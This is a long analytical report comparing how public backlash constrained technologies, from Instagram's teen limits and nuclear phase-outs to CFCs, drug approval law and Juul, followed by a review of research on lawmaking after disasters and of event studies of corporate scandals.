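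The night block has a better scientific basis than the claim that Instagram caused the rise in teenage depression. Hale and two colleagues found that on nights when young people used their phones more than usual, they fell asleep more than an hour later and slept over 20 minutes less. The study compared each person with themselves, so differences between heavy and light users cannot explain the result, but some participants may have picked up the phone because they could not sleep.

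The verdicts do not resolve the scientific dispute. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence had probably harmed one person.

### Australia's age limit

Australia went further than any American state by barring children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms, even with their parents' permission, from December 10, 2025. Companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent this face fines of up to A$49.5 million. In a YouGov poll in November 2024, 77 percent of Australians backed the law.

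By August 2026 Meta had blocked 756,000 accounts, but the country's online safety regulator found that most underage users were still getting onto social media, often by changing their birth date, according to Social Media Today. The number of blocked accounts is a poor measure of success because a child can have several accounts and open new ones. The law may work better for younger children who have never had an account, but it will take years to find out. There is not yet good evidence on whether the law has improved sleep or mental health.

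### Answers to the five questions so far

The lag for harm to teenagers was about five years, measured from the 2021 leaks to the New Mexico order and the Meta settlement. It could be eight or nine years if measured from the warnings researchers were giving by 2017, and it will be longer if the new limits do not reduce the harm. The lag for Cambridge Analytica is unclear because Facebook ended the practice before any binding rule did.

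The data scandal changed privacy settings and paperwork more than the product. The limits for teenagers would be a larger change, but it is too early to say whether they will be cosmetic, since that depends on how many parents lift them and how many teenagers pass as adults. It is also too early to judge whether the harm has fallen, and the first public audit summary is due in late 2027 at the earliest.

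Neither wave of anger has reduced Meta's sales. Its advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026, $59.4 billion, was larger than its total revenue in 2018. Profit fell slightly in that quarter because of a $2.4 billion legal charge.

Nobody can measure displacement before the limits begin, but the research letter gives reason to expect a lot of it. Moving from Instagram to TikTok is much easier than moving from OxyContin to heroin, and much less dangerous.

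## Case histories in which a technology was stopped or shrunk

Cigarettes, gasoline, cars and social media stayed on the market after the public turned against them, but some other technologies were stopped or shrunk. Italy and Germany closed all their nuclear power plants, and the world stopped making nearly all ozone-destroying chemicals. Drug companies lost the right to sell new medicines without testing them, and the e-cigarette maker Juul lost about 98 percent of its value in four years. These cases are the best evidence that public anger can do more than delay a profitable product or change its price, though some of the products were easy to replace or already in financial trouble.

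### Nuclear power after three accidents

Public reaction to nuclear accidents has not depended much on the number of deaths. Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, but the radiation that escaped did too little harm to measure, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). The explosion and fire at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 killed about 30 people within three months. The World Health Organization estimates about 9,000 additional cancer deaths. At Fukushima in Japan, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the reactors' cooling in March 2011. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation, and estimates of later cancer deaths range from zero to a few hundred.

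Italy reacted most strongly to Chernobyl. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that the antinuclear side won 70 to 80 percent of the vote on each of three technical questions about nuclear power in 1987. Italy had shut its four plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 planned new reactors, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in a referendum three months after Fukushima.

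Germany took longer to close its nuclear plants. Its government adopted a slow phase-out in 2000, but Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives in 2010, which promised the power companies tens of billions of euros in extra profit. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Merkel reversed the extension within months. Germany closed eight reactors that year and the last three in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The companies sued, and the government later agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

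The German case is the strongest evidence from nuclear power against the pessimistic view. Germany's reactors were already built and cheap to run, so their owners lost profits they could count on, whereas a company considering a new reactor may doubt that it will ever make money.

The same accidents had much less effect in France and China. France began building reactors on a large scale after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from them. It plans to build at least six more large reactors, according to ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025). China stopped approving reactors for more than a year after Fukushima and then resumed. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* reports 58 operating reactors there and an average of 10 approvals a year between 2022 and 2025.

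One explanation is that voters can stop reactors only where politicians must listen to them. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared 34 countries that have had nuclear plants. After Chernobyl, the average democracy added 0.7 to 1.2 fewer reactors a year than before, while the decline in other countries was at most 0.3. But this explanation doesn't account for France, which is also a democracy. And because reactors take years to build, a sudden drop in new reactors in 1986 must partly reflect decisions that companies and governments made a decade earlier.

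### Three Mile Island and the American reactors

U.S. utilities canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered no more for decades. AI Impacts largely blames regulation. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Regulators often changed requirements during construction. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the Three Mile Island accident itself turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the American fleet.

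Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that utilities had abandoned about 40 percent of all canceled reactors before 1979, which does not fit well with the argument that the accident was the main cause of the cancellations. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil shock to about 3 percent from the late 1970s. Utilities normally kept 15 to 20 percent more generating capacity than they needed at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more, so many had no use for another plant.

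Interest rates also reached about 20 percent around 1980. Most of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity, so borrowing costs matter more than they do for a gas plant. A $1 billion loan grows to $2.2 billion over ten years at 8 percent interest, and to $4.0 billion at 15 percent.

Koomey and Hultman show that the accident was not the main cause of the decline, but public opposition may still have mattered. Protesters had stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and safety rules were already getting stricter by 1970. Some of the rise in costs therefore came from public concern that existed before the accident. Nobody has measured how much, and costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had not had a comparable accident.

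Makarin and colleagues point out that the number of working American reactors kept rising after Three Mile Island and stopped rising after Chernobyl. This is weak evidence of Chernobyl's effect, because the reactors that opened in the 1980s had been ordered by 1973, and those orders were running out anyway.

Their evidence on Congress is more useful. After Chernobyl, members voted against nuclear power more often when they received more money from fossil fuel companies, and the link was strongest on close votes. No such pattern existed before the accident. The donations may not have caused the votes, since companies may have given money to politicians who were already changing their minds. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. People who feared nuclear power clearly had a rich industry on their side, whereas cigarette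 makers never faced an industry with as much to gain from their defeat.

### The cost of closing plants and the recent reversals

Closing reactors ended their accident risk but moved harm elsewhere. A study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, cited by AI Impacts, found that closing half of Germany's reactors raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, caused $1.8 billion a year in climate damage and led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth $0.2 billion. Italy now imports much of its electricity from nuclear plants in neighboring countries.

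Several governments are now reconsidering nuclear power. On September 23, 2026, Italy's Senate approved a legal framework for new reactors by 81 votes to 51, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The law does not authorize any reactor, and construction is still years away. In a June survey, about 55 percent of Italians supported new plants, with the highest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

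Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has called the country's nuclear exit a "serious strategic mistake", according to Nuclear Engineering International, but DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) reports that he considers a return impossible. In June 2026 former plant managers urged him to restart the reactors, citing a report, prepared with the help of a pro-nuclear group, that up to 14 could run again. They conceded that the power companies have no interest in restarting them under the current rules. Dismantling makes the exit harder to reverse each year, so a constraint that destroys equipment can remain in effect after public anger fades.

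In the United States, demand from AI data centers has revived interest in nuclear power. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, according to Physics Today, and in 2024 its owner announced a plan to reopen it and sell the power to Microsoft. Regulators are also considering a proposal, described in SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*, to let some reactors be built without the thick concrete and steel shell that contains radiation if the builder can show on paper that safety would not suffer. Hinderstein (2026), in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*, warns that an accident in a new design would probably set the industry back again.

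### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

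DuPont, which made about half of American CFCs, asked for more research. It also promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a health hazard, much as Robert Kehoe had promised for leaded gasoline in 1925. Buyers of spray cans could switch to pumps and roll-ons without waiting for proof, and manufacturers could use propane and butane, which were cheaper than CFCs. The household products company S. C. Johnson dropped CFCs in 1975, Oregon banned them in sprays the same year, and federal agencies banned nearly all CFC sprays in 1978, only four years after the first warning.

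The ban did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning or foam, because these uses had no ready substitute for CFCs. World CFC production dipped and then returned to about its 1974 level by the mid-1980s. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around 1981, when the Reagan administration made further rules look unlikely.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. Countries had signed the Vienna Convention two months earlier, although AI Impacts lists both it and the Montreal Protocol as results of the discovery. The convention set up cooperation on research but required no cuts in CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required them to phase out CFCs completely by 1996.

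Substitutes for CFCs helped the treaty succeed, but contrary to a common explanation, DuPont did not have them ready to sell when it came out in favor of international limits in 1986. It knew which chemicals might replace CFCs in refrigerators but was not producing them commercially. It estimated that commercial production would take about five years and that customers would not pay the higher price while CFCs remained legal. The prospect of rules therefore made the substitutes worth developing, which later made it easier to accept stricter rules.

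DuPont also had reason to fear that the United States would act alone, whereas a treaty would bind its foreign competitors as well. An environmental group had sued the EPA and obtained a deadline for a decision on further limits. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. When DuPont decided in May 1984 to keep using C8, it had no good substitute and no regulation to fear. The company made opposite choices within a few years, which suggests that its circumstances mattered more than its ethics.

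Countries have since cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 99 percent. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so countries agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

### How two disasters led to drug approval

In 1937, a liquid medicine made by the Tennessee company S. E. Massengill killed 105 patients. The company had checked its flavor, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The FDA could seize the remaining stock only because the name "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, and it did not. If the company had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal basis to act.

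Lawmakers were able to add a safety requirement to Senator Copeland's existing bill. Under the 1938 act, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and it could begin selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

This system protected most Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that a German company, Chemie Grünenthal, began selling in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for nausea. In November 1961 the German doctor Widukind Lenz linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and Chemie Grünenthal withdrew it within weeks. About 10,000 affected babies were born worldwide. An American company had applied to sell the drug in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety data. At least 17 affected babies were born in the United States, where the American company had given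 samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

The resulting American law mostly addressed a different problem. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill would have limited drug patents and required proof that medicines worked. A Senate committee removed much of it in June 1962. In July the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, and by October Congress had unanimously passed a stronger bill. It required companies to demonstrate effectiveness in controlled trials and wait for the FDA's approval, but it did not restore the patent limits. As with the privacy law that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, lawmakers drew on an existing draft, and the industry kept what mattered most to its profits.

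The 1962 law changed what companies could sell. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that it had cleared since 1938, it judged roughly a third ineffective. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had also reduced the number of new drugs introduced each year, which he calculated had fallen by more than half. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries.

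### Juul

Juul, a small e-cigarette with a high dose of nicotine and flavors such as mango, went on sale in 2015 and soon spread through American high schools. In December 2018 the cigarette company Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul's maker. The estimates of the whole company's value in the table are the values Altria later gave its stake, divided by 35 percent.

| Year | High school students who had vaped in the past month | Implied value of Juul at year end |
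|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7% | |
| 2018 | 20.8% | $37 billion |
| 2019 | 27.5% | $12 billion |
| 2020 | 19.6% | $5 billion |
| 2022 | 14.1% | $0.7 billion |
| 2024 | 7.8% | |

Altria gave up its Juul stake in 2023 in return for rights to some of Juul's technology. Juul agreed to pay well over $2 billion to settle claims by states, schools and users.

The FDA gained the power to require approval for e-cigarettes in 2016, but it postponed the deadline for applications until 2022. Health groups sued, and a judge moved the deadline to 2020. Juul stopped selling its sweet flavors in stores in 2018 and online in 2019, then dropped mint. Congress raised the age for buying tobacco products to 21 in December 2019, and the FDA restricted flavored cartridges in February 2020.

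The government finished its 2020 school survey in March, just as the pandemic closed schools, so neither the pandemic nor the new FDA limits can explain much of the first decline in teenage vaping. More likely causes are Juul's withdrawal of flavors, the higher age limit, and a scare over lung injuries that killed 68 people. Investigators traced most of those injuries to black-market cannabis vapes, not to Juul. Later declines are harder to explain because the pandemic kept teenagers at home.

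Many teenagers moved to disposable e-cigarettes, which the FDA's 2020 flavor limits did not cover. Total teenage use still fell by more than 70 percent between 2019 and 2024, so the switch offset only part of the drop in use of other e-cigarettes.

Public anger and regulation took away most of Juul's value and all its flavors except tobacco and menthol, but adults can still buy the product. The FDA ordered it off the market in June 2022, but a court paused the order a day later and the agency withdrew it in 2024. In July 2025 the FDA authorized the device with tobacco and menthol pods because it judged that the benefit to adult smokers who switch outweighed the risk to young people.

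### What AI Impacts concluded about valuable technologies

AI Impacts drew general lessons from its studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and medical trials that infect volunteers. One is that social norms are strong when they support enforceable rules. A company that broke safety law to build a reactor would lose its reputation as well as its license. Another is that regulators lean toward caution because they get blamed for approving something that goes wrong but get little credit for approving something good.

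Scientists also have unusual influence while a technology is young. Research on cooling the climate was nearly taboo until a prominent climate scientist published a paper on it in 2006. The number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within about two years.

AI Impacts calls some of these lessons very speculative and says the writing sounds more confident than the author is. It also doubts that the lessons transfer fully to AI. A half-built reactor is easy to recognize, but a data center training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine.

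In AI Impacts' list of warning signs, events with little relevance to a technology sometimes affected it more than relevant ones did. Opposition to genetically modified crops in Europe rose sharply after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved such crops. The theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory has led to no significant policy change, despite millions of deaths from the disease. But the list mostly contains events that preceded new policies, and AI Impacts did not study every entry closely, so the list cannot show how often a warning leads to action.

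### The case histories compared

| Case | Lag | Did the product change? | Did the harm fall? | Sales and profit | Where the harm moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 15 to 33 years | Hardly | Smoking rate fell, but annual deaths stayed high | Sales fell, profit rose | Other nicotine products and other countries |
| Leaded gasoline | About 50 years, or 10 from Patterson's paper | Yes, lead removed | Yes, sharply | Refiners did well, additive makers lost their market | Poorer countries, other additives |
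| Cars | About 45 years, or 15 from crash research | Yes inside, but not speed or size | Per mile, but hardly in total | Held up | Light trucks, people on foot |
| OxyContin | About 11 years | Yes, in 2010 | No, deaths kept rising | Grew for years, then Purdue dissolved | Opana, heroin, fentanyl |
| Social media and teenagers | About 5 years | Main limits due by February 2027 | Not yet known | Still growing | Probably to rival apps |
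| Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | Months to 4 years after an accident | Plants closed | Accident risk ended, pollution deaths rose in Germany | Owners lost the plants | Coal, gas, imported power |
| CFCs | 4 years for sprays, 13 for the treaty | Yes, replaced | Yes, slowly | Makers sold substitutes | The climate |
| New medicines | Under a year, twice | Yes, testing required | Yes, for untested and useless drugs | Industry stayed profitable | Patients who waited longer for new drugs |
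| Juul | About 2 years | Yes, sweet flavors removed | Yes, youth vaping fell by over 70% | Value fell by about 98% | Disposable e-cigarettes |

The lag for nuclear power starts at each accident, although people had warned about reactors for decades. Juul's lag starts with the sharp rise in teenage vaping in 2018 and ends with the FDA's flavor limits.

### Conditions that recur where constraint was real

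Four conditions appear repeatedly in the cases where the product or its use changed most:

1. The harm was quick, and people could trace it to the product.
2. Buyers had a substitute.
3. A regulator had power over sale.
4. Someone had already drafted a solution.

Drug laws passed quickly because the harm was quick and traceable, and doctors could name the medicine that had killed a patient or injured a baby. The harm from leaded gasoline and cigarettes was slower and harder to trace. CFCs are the main exception to this pattern, because governments restricted CFC sprays before anyone had observed the damage. They seem to have acted without known victims because the scientists were trusted and the sprays were easy to replace.

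A technology is easier to restrict when a substitute exists, but whether people end up better off depends on how safe the substitute is. Unleaded gasoline was safer than the leaded gasoline it replaced. But coal replaced some of Germany's nuclear power, and some Americans switched from prescription opioids to heroin, and both of those substitutes were more dangerous.

A regulator's power to restrict sales matters only if the regulator uses it. California suspended Cruise's permits within 22 days of a crash that injured a pedestrian, and states that required triplicate prescription forms limited OxyContin before it could spread. But the FDA had authority over Juul for years while teenage vaping grew, and it had approved OxyContin.

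Congress already had draft legislation to work from when it strengthened US drug law in 1938 and 1962, and Germany already had a nuclear phase-out plan from 2000. For lead in gasoline, regulators could use the Clean Air Act, which Congress had written mainly with other pollutants in mind.

Profit still matters when these conditions hold, since the business DuPont gave up was small and the one drug makers kept was large. The German power companies and Juul's investors lost the most, so they are the best evidence that a constraint can override profit. Both lost to competitors as well as regulators, because people kept using electricity and many teenagers kept vaping.

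The list of conditions also comes from cases whose outcomes were already known. Four conditions that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations, more than the nine cases, so the list could fit all of them partly by chance. Social media is a fairer test because its outcome is still open. Teenagers have plenty of other apps and the states have drafted limits, but the harm is slow and hard to trace, and no American regulator can stop Meta from offering Instagram. If the four conditions are the right ones, the new limits should reduce teenagers' use of Meta's apps more than they reduce the harm.

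## Statistical studies of lawmaking after disasters

Nine well-known cases cannot show how often visible harm leads to a law, so political scientists and economists have studied many events at once. They mostly find that disasters bring news coverage, hearings and new bills. The evidence that disasters bring stricter laws is much weaker. In the largest American study, which covers mass shootings, the clearest legal change was that gun laws became looser.

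### Focusing events

John Kingdon, who described policy windows, also coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland made Kingdon's loose definition precise enough to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists Birkland's four conditions: the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that harm is possible, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get.

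The 1924 deaths at the Bayway lead plant meet this definition of a focusing event, but lung cancer from cigarettes and lead in city air do not. Statistics on focusing events therefore provide little evidence about products that injure people slowly.

Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured attention by counting stories in the *New York Times* and testimony at congressional hearings. The size of a disaster mattered, but so did whether organized groups were ready to use it. Hurricanes did enormous damage, but few organized groups campaigned for better preparation between storms. After earthquakes, an established community of scientists and engineers could bring proposals to hearings. Environmental groups could use an oil spill against an easily identified company. Nuclear power also had organized opponents, but the industry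 had as much at stake, and the two sides disputed what an accident had proved.

Congressional attention is also not closely tied to the number of victims. DeLeo and colleagues found that an increase of only about eight human cases of bird flu in a quarter was associated with roughly a third more mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record*.

### Five environmental disasters and Congress

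*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) tests whether disasters change how members of Congress vote. It covers the discovery of buried chemical waste at Love Canal, New York, in 1978, the Three Mile Island accident, the 1984 gas leak that killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, the Chernobyl explosion, and the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Kahn collected House votes on 380 environmental measures between 1973 and 2002, 15 of which dealt with one of the five disasters. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had identified the important votes and the pro-environment side of each. Kahn compared each member's votes on the 15 measures with the same member's votes on other environmental measures that year.

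Members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the disaster measures and more likely to miss those votes.

Kahn's explanation is that environmentalists asked for more after a disaster. Sponsors of disaster bills took the environmental side in 73 percent of their own votes, compared with 57 percent for sponsors of other environmental bills. In votes up to 1998, the gap between disaster measures and others was 3.3 points. Once Kahn controlled for the sponsor's voting record, it shrank to 0.7 points and was not statistically significant. Two votes on November 29, 1979, eight months after Three Mile Island, fit this account. The House voted 254 to 135 against a six-month halt to new nuclear construction permits, but 217 to 161 for requiring the nuclear regulator to report which reactors met its safety rules.

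The League's list also leaves out most near-unanimous votes, such as the House's 350 to 10 vote after Three Mile Island for more money to train inspectors. Kahn's result therefore applies to contested proposals and probably understates the disasters' effect on lawmaking.

Comparing two House votes avoids part of this problem. In 1975 and 1987, the House voted on similar proposals to make the nuclear industry liable for more of the damage from an accident. Of the about 130 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting the change to opposing it and only 5 switched the other way, even though the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents had happened between the votes.

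After disasters, liberal members became more likely to take the environmental side on disaster measures, and conservative members became less likely. The response also varied with campaign funding. A member who took no corporate money was 5.7 points more likely to vote for the environmental side, but each additional 10 percentage points of corporate funding lowered the probability by 7.5 points. By these figures, the effect turns negative once corporations supply about 8 percent of a member's funds. However, Kahn could match only about half of the members to funding records, and companies may have given to members who already agreed with them.

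### Gestures and new institutions

All five disasters received heavy coverage, but what followed them in the United States varied a great deal.

| Disaster | Main American response | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Love Canal | Superfund | Paid for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, about $30 billion by 2000 |
| Three Mile Island | Tighter nuclear oversight | Required better emergency planning and operator training, added inspectors |
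| Bhopal | Toxics Release Inventory | Made factories report their chemical emissions |
| Chernobyl | Very little | The regulator judged that American reactors already dealt with the causes |
| *Exxon Valdez* | Oil Pollution Act of 1990 | Made spillers pay for cleanup and damage |

These responses cover much of the range that *Policy Shock* describes. Kahn suggests that the nature of the problem explains much of the difference. A company that is still operating will respond to fines and embarrassment, so the government can run a small program. The emissions inventory, for example, received $6.6 million of the EPA's $8.4 billion budget in 2004. Nobody could fine the owners of thousands of abandoned waste sites, so the EPA had to find the sites and clean them up itself.

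The *Exxon Valdez* law also depended on earlier work. Lawmakers had spent years on the details of a national oil-spill law, but Congress had been deadlocked over it since 1975. The spill ended the deadlock within about 17 months.

Creating a large new institution can be an unhelpful response to a disaster. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that emergency crews performed reasonably well in New York and at the Pentagon on September 11, 2001, and that the attacks revealed failures mainly in intelligence and security. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles floods and hurricanes, into the new Department of Homeland Security. The FBI and CIA had far more to do with preventing attacks but stayed out of the department, while FEMA was politically weaker and could not rally supporters to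 resist. Birkland thinks the move made the country worse at dealing with natural disasters, though FEMA was already in decline before the attacks.

*Policy Shock* proposes permanent expert agencies to investigate crises, which might make such mismatches rarer. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates every American airline crash and recommends changes whether or not the public is angry.

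### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Mass shootings allow a stronger test than industrial disasters because they are numerous and their timing and location are nearly random. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014. They counted shootings that killed at least four people, had no connection to gangs, drugs or other crime, and included at least three victims who were not the shooter's relatives or partners. Such shootings caused about 0.13 percent of American gun deaths.

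Like the study of OxyContin and triplicate forms, this one compares changes in states with and without a mass shooting. A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the following year by about 15 percent, or about 2.4 bills in an average state. Shootings that killed more people or got more television coverage led to more bills, but the deadliest ones also got the most coverage, so the two effects are hard to separate. Luca and colleagues estimate that each death in a mass shooting influenced the number of bills as much as about 125 ordinary gun homicides. That ratio is very rough because the measured effect of ordinary homicides was too small to distinguish from zero.

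The researchers hired eight people to read summaries of the new laws without knowing the purpose of the study. Two people read each summary and judged whether the law tightened or loosened gun control. They agreed only 52 percent of the time, so the researchers analyzed direction using only the 1,184 laws, 37 percent of the total, that both readers said tightened gun control or both said loosened it. These shared judgments matched the researchers' own more than 90 percent of the time.

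| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +48% | +11% (uncertain) |
| Gun laws passed | +32% | +7% (uncertain) |
| Laws loosening gun control | +115% | Fewer (uncertain) |
| Laws tightening gun control | No clear change | No clear change |

"Uncertain" means that the true effect could be zero.

The study found that states loosened their gun laws after shootings only where Republicans controlled the legislature, though people often summarize it as a finding about states in general. Over the whole period, states passed 872 laws that clearly tightened gun control and 312 that clearly loosened it. The average state passed a loosening law about once every four years, so doubling that rate after a shooting adds roughly one law for every three or four shootings. The increase is somewhat larger in Republican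 states, which passed more loosening laws to begin with.

The finding on tightening is also uncertain. For Democratic legislatures, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third in the number of laws tightening gun control. Such laws did increase under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, but this result rests on 11 cases. A single shooting can lead a state to both tighten and loosen its gun laws. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, the Republican legislature within weeks raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, and the next year it let more teachers carry guns.

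Organization is a likely reason for the pattern, as in Birkland's four kinds of disaster. Both sides gained attention, but gun-rights supporters were better prepared to use it. Luca and colleagues cite research that these supporters were more likely than their opponents to write letters and give money, and that gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that gun-control advocates have since become better organized and will have specific proposals ready when the issue next makes news.

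*Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf 2021) estimates that a mass shooting reduced the vote share of Republicans, the party that loosened gun laws, by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened. This probably did little to worry state legislators, since one county is a small part of most states and the party's other supporters favored looser laws.

Comparing states cannot detect an increase in lawmaking that occurs in every state at once after a shooting. The total response to the most famous shootings may have been larger than the study suggests, and could have favored either stricter or looser gun laws.

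### Disasters in many countries, and repeated disasters

International studies find even less connection between harm and policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries' progress in preparing for natural disasters between 2007 and 2015. About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement. But countries with more frequent or severe disasters than usual did not improve faster, and on some measures they improved slightly less. The data are weak because governments scored their own progress on a five-point scale, and a government may rate itself more harshly just after a disaster has exposed its failings.

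In *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) argue that a disaster makes voters more worried about the next one, but that rebuilding uses up the money and official time that prevention would need. Their example is the storms that hit Western Europe in 1990. Public concern about global warming rose more in countries with more damage, but the four countries with the most unusual number of disasters passed fewer laws to cut emissions over the next decade than 12 others did. The researchers acknowledge that, with four countries, this is only an illustration. Counting laws also ignores how strong they are. Denmark, one of the four, adopted a carbon tax in 1992.

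Reconstruction should matter less when a product causes the harm, because an oil spill or a dangerous medicine does not usually damage a country's budget, and the government can make the company pay.

*An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change* (O'Donovan, 2017) examined when American states adopted programs to buy flood-prone land from its owners, using records of floods over the preceding ten years. Single events triggered adoption, as the standard theory predicts. Floods that accumulated over the three years before a decision also seemed to matter, but O'Donovan calls this result exploratory. If it holds up, a series of moderate harms could prompt lawmakers to act as effectively as one spectacular harm does.

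### Narrative numbing

*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) argues that the public has become harder to shock. It attributes this to the COVID-19 pandemic, which brought large amounts of information and misinformation along with political division. The study used Google searches to measure interest in 18 hurricanes over a year, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before.

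Six storms are a small sample. If the earlier group included one or two unusually destructive hurricanes, average interest would have fallen afterwards even without people growing numb. People may also have moved from Google to other apps for their news. The study measures searches, so it cannot show whether lawmakers responded less.

There is better evidence for the simpler claim that news stories compete. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes research that paired similar events, one of which dominated the news for at least a week while the other did not. To dominate, a story needed a dramatic event, a political climate in which it resonated, and free space on the news agenda. In a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters, which Luca and colleagues cite, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the United States was less likely to send relief when other big stories, such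 as the Olympics, filled the news. But officials decide on relief quickly, while a law takes months or years, so a crowded news week should matter less for legislation.

### From a new law to less harm

Most of these studies count bills, hearings, votes or searches. They don't record whether anyone changed a product or whether fewer people got hurt. DeLeo and colleagues warn that even a new law does not prove that a government learned anything, because many laws only send more money to existing programs. They list 11 federal laws on COVID-19 from March to August 2020, all of which dealt with the immediate effects of the pandemic and not with preventing the next one.

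Enforcement can fail as well. According to UCLA Anderson Review, more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states have passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

Luca and colleagues also tried to measure whether the gun laws that followed shootings changed the number of gun deaths, but there were too few shootings to tell. Kahn cites research on Superfund that could not detect a faster rise in home prices near cleaned-up sites than near similar uncleaned sites. Home prices are an indirect measure, since buyers may not trust the cleanup even if it removed the danger.

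The studies also don't measure long-term effects. The gun study looks one year ahead, and Kahn looks only at votes soon after each disaster. The Oil Pollution Act required new tankers to have double hulls but gave the last older ships until 2015, so a researcher who checked after five years would have missed much of its effect on the product. The same researcher would have overestimated the effect of the 2010 financial reform, because the limits it ordered on bankers' pay never came into force.

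## Studies of how customers and investors react to scandals

Even without a new law, a company has a reason to change its product if a scandal drives customers away, or if investors sell because they expect it to. Economists have measured both reactions and found that they depend heavily on who was hurt. Companies that cheat their own customers or investors tend to lose far more than the legal penalty, while companies that hurt bystanders mostly lose only the penalty.

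### How an event study works

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a sudden fall after bad news is a rough estimate of what the news will cost. But share prices also move for other reasons. An event study compares the stock's return on the day of the news with the return that its usual relationship to the market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

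Researchers estimate α and β from the months before the news. α is the stock's average return on days when the market does not move, and β measures how strongly the stock responds to market movements.

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day newspapers report a chemical leak at its plant, the market falls 1 percent and the company's shares fall 4.2 percent. They would have fallen 1.2 percent anyway, so the abnormal return is −3 percent, or a loss of $300 million. If investors expect the company to pay $250 million in fines, damages and cleanup costs, the other $50 million is the reputational penalty, which is the profit they expect it to lose because customers, lenders and suppliers will treat it less favorably.

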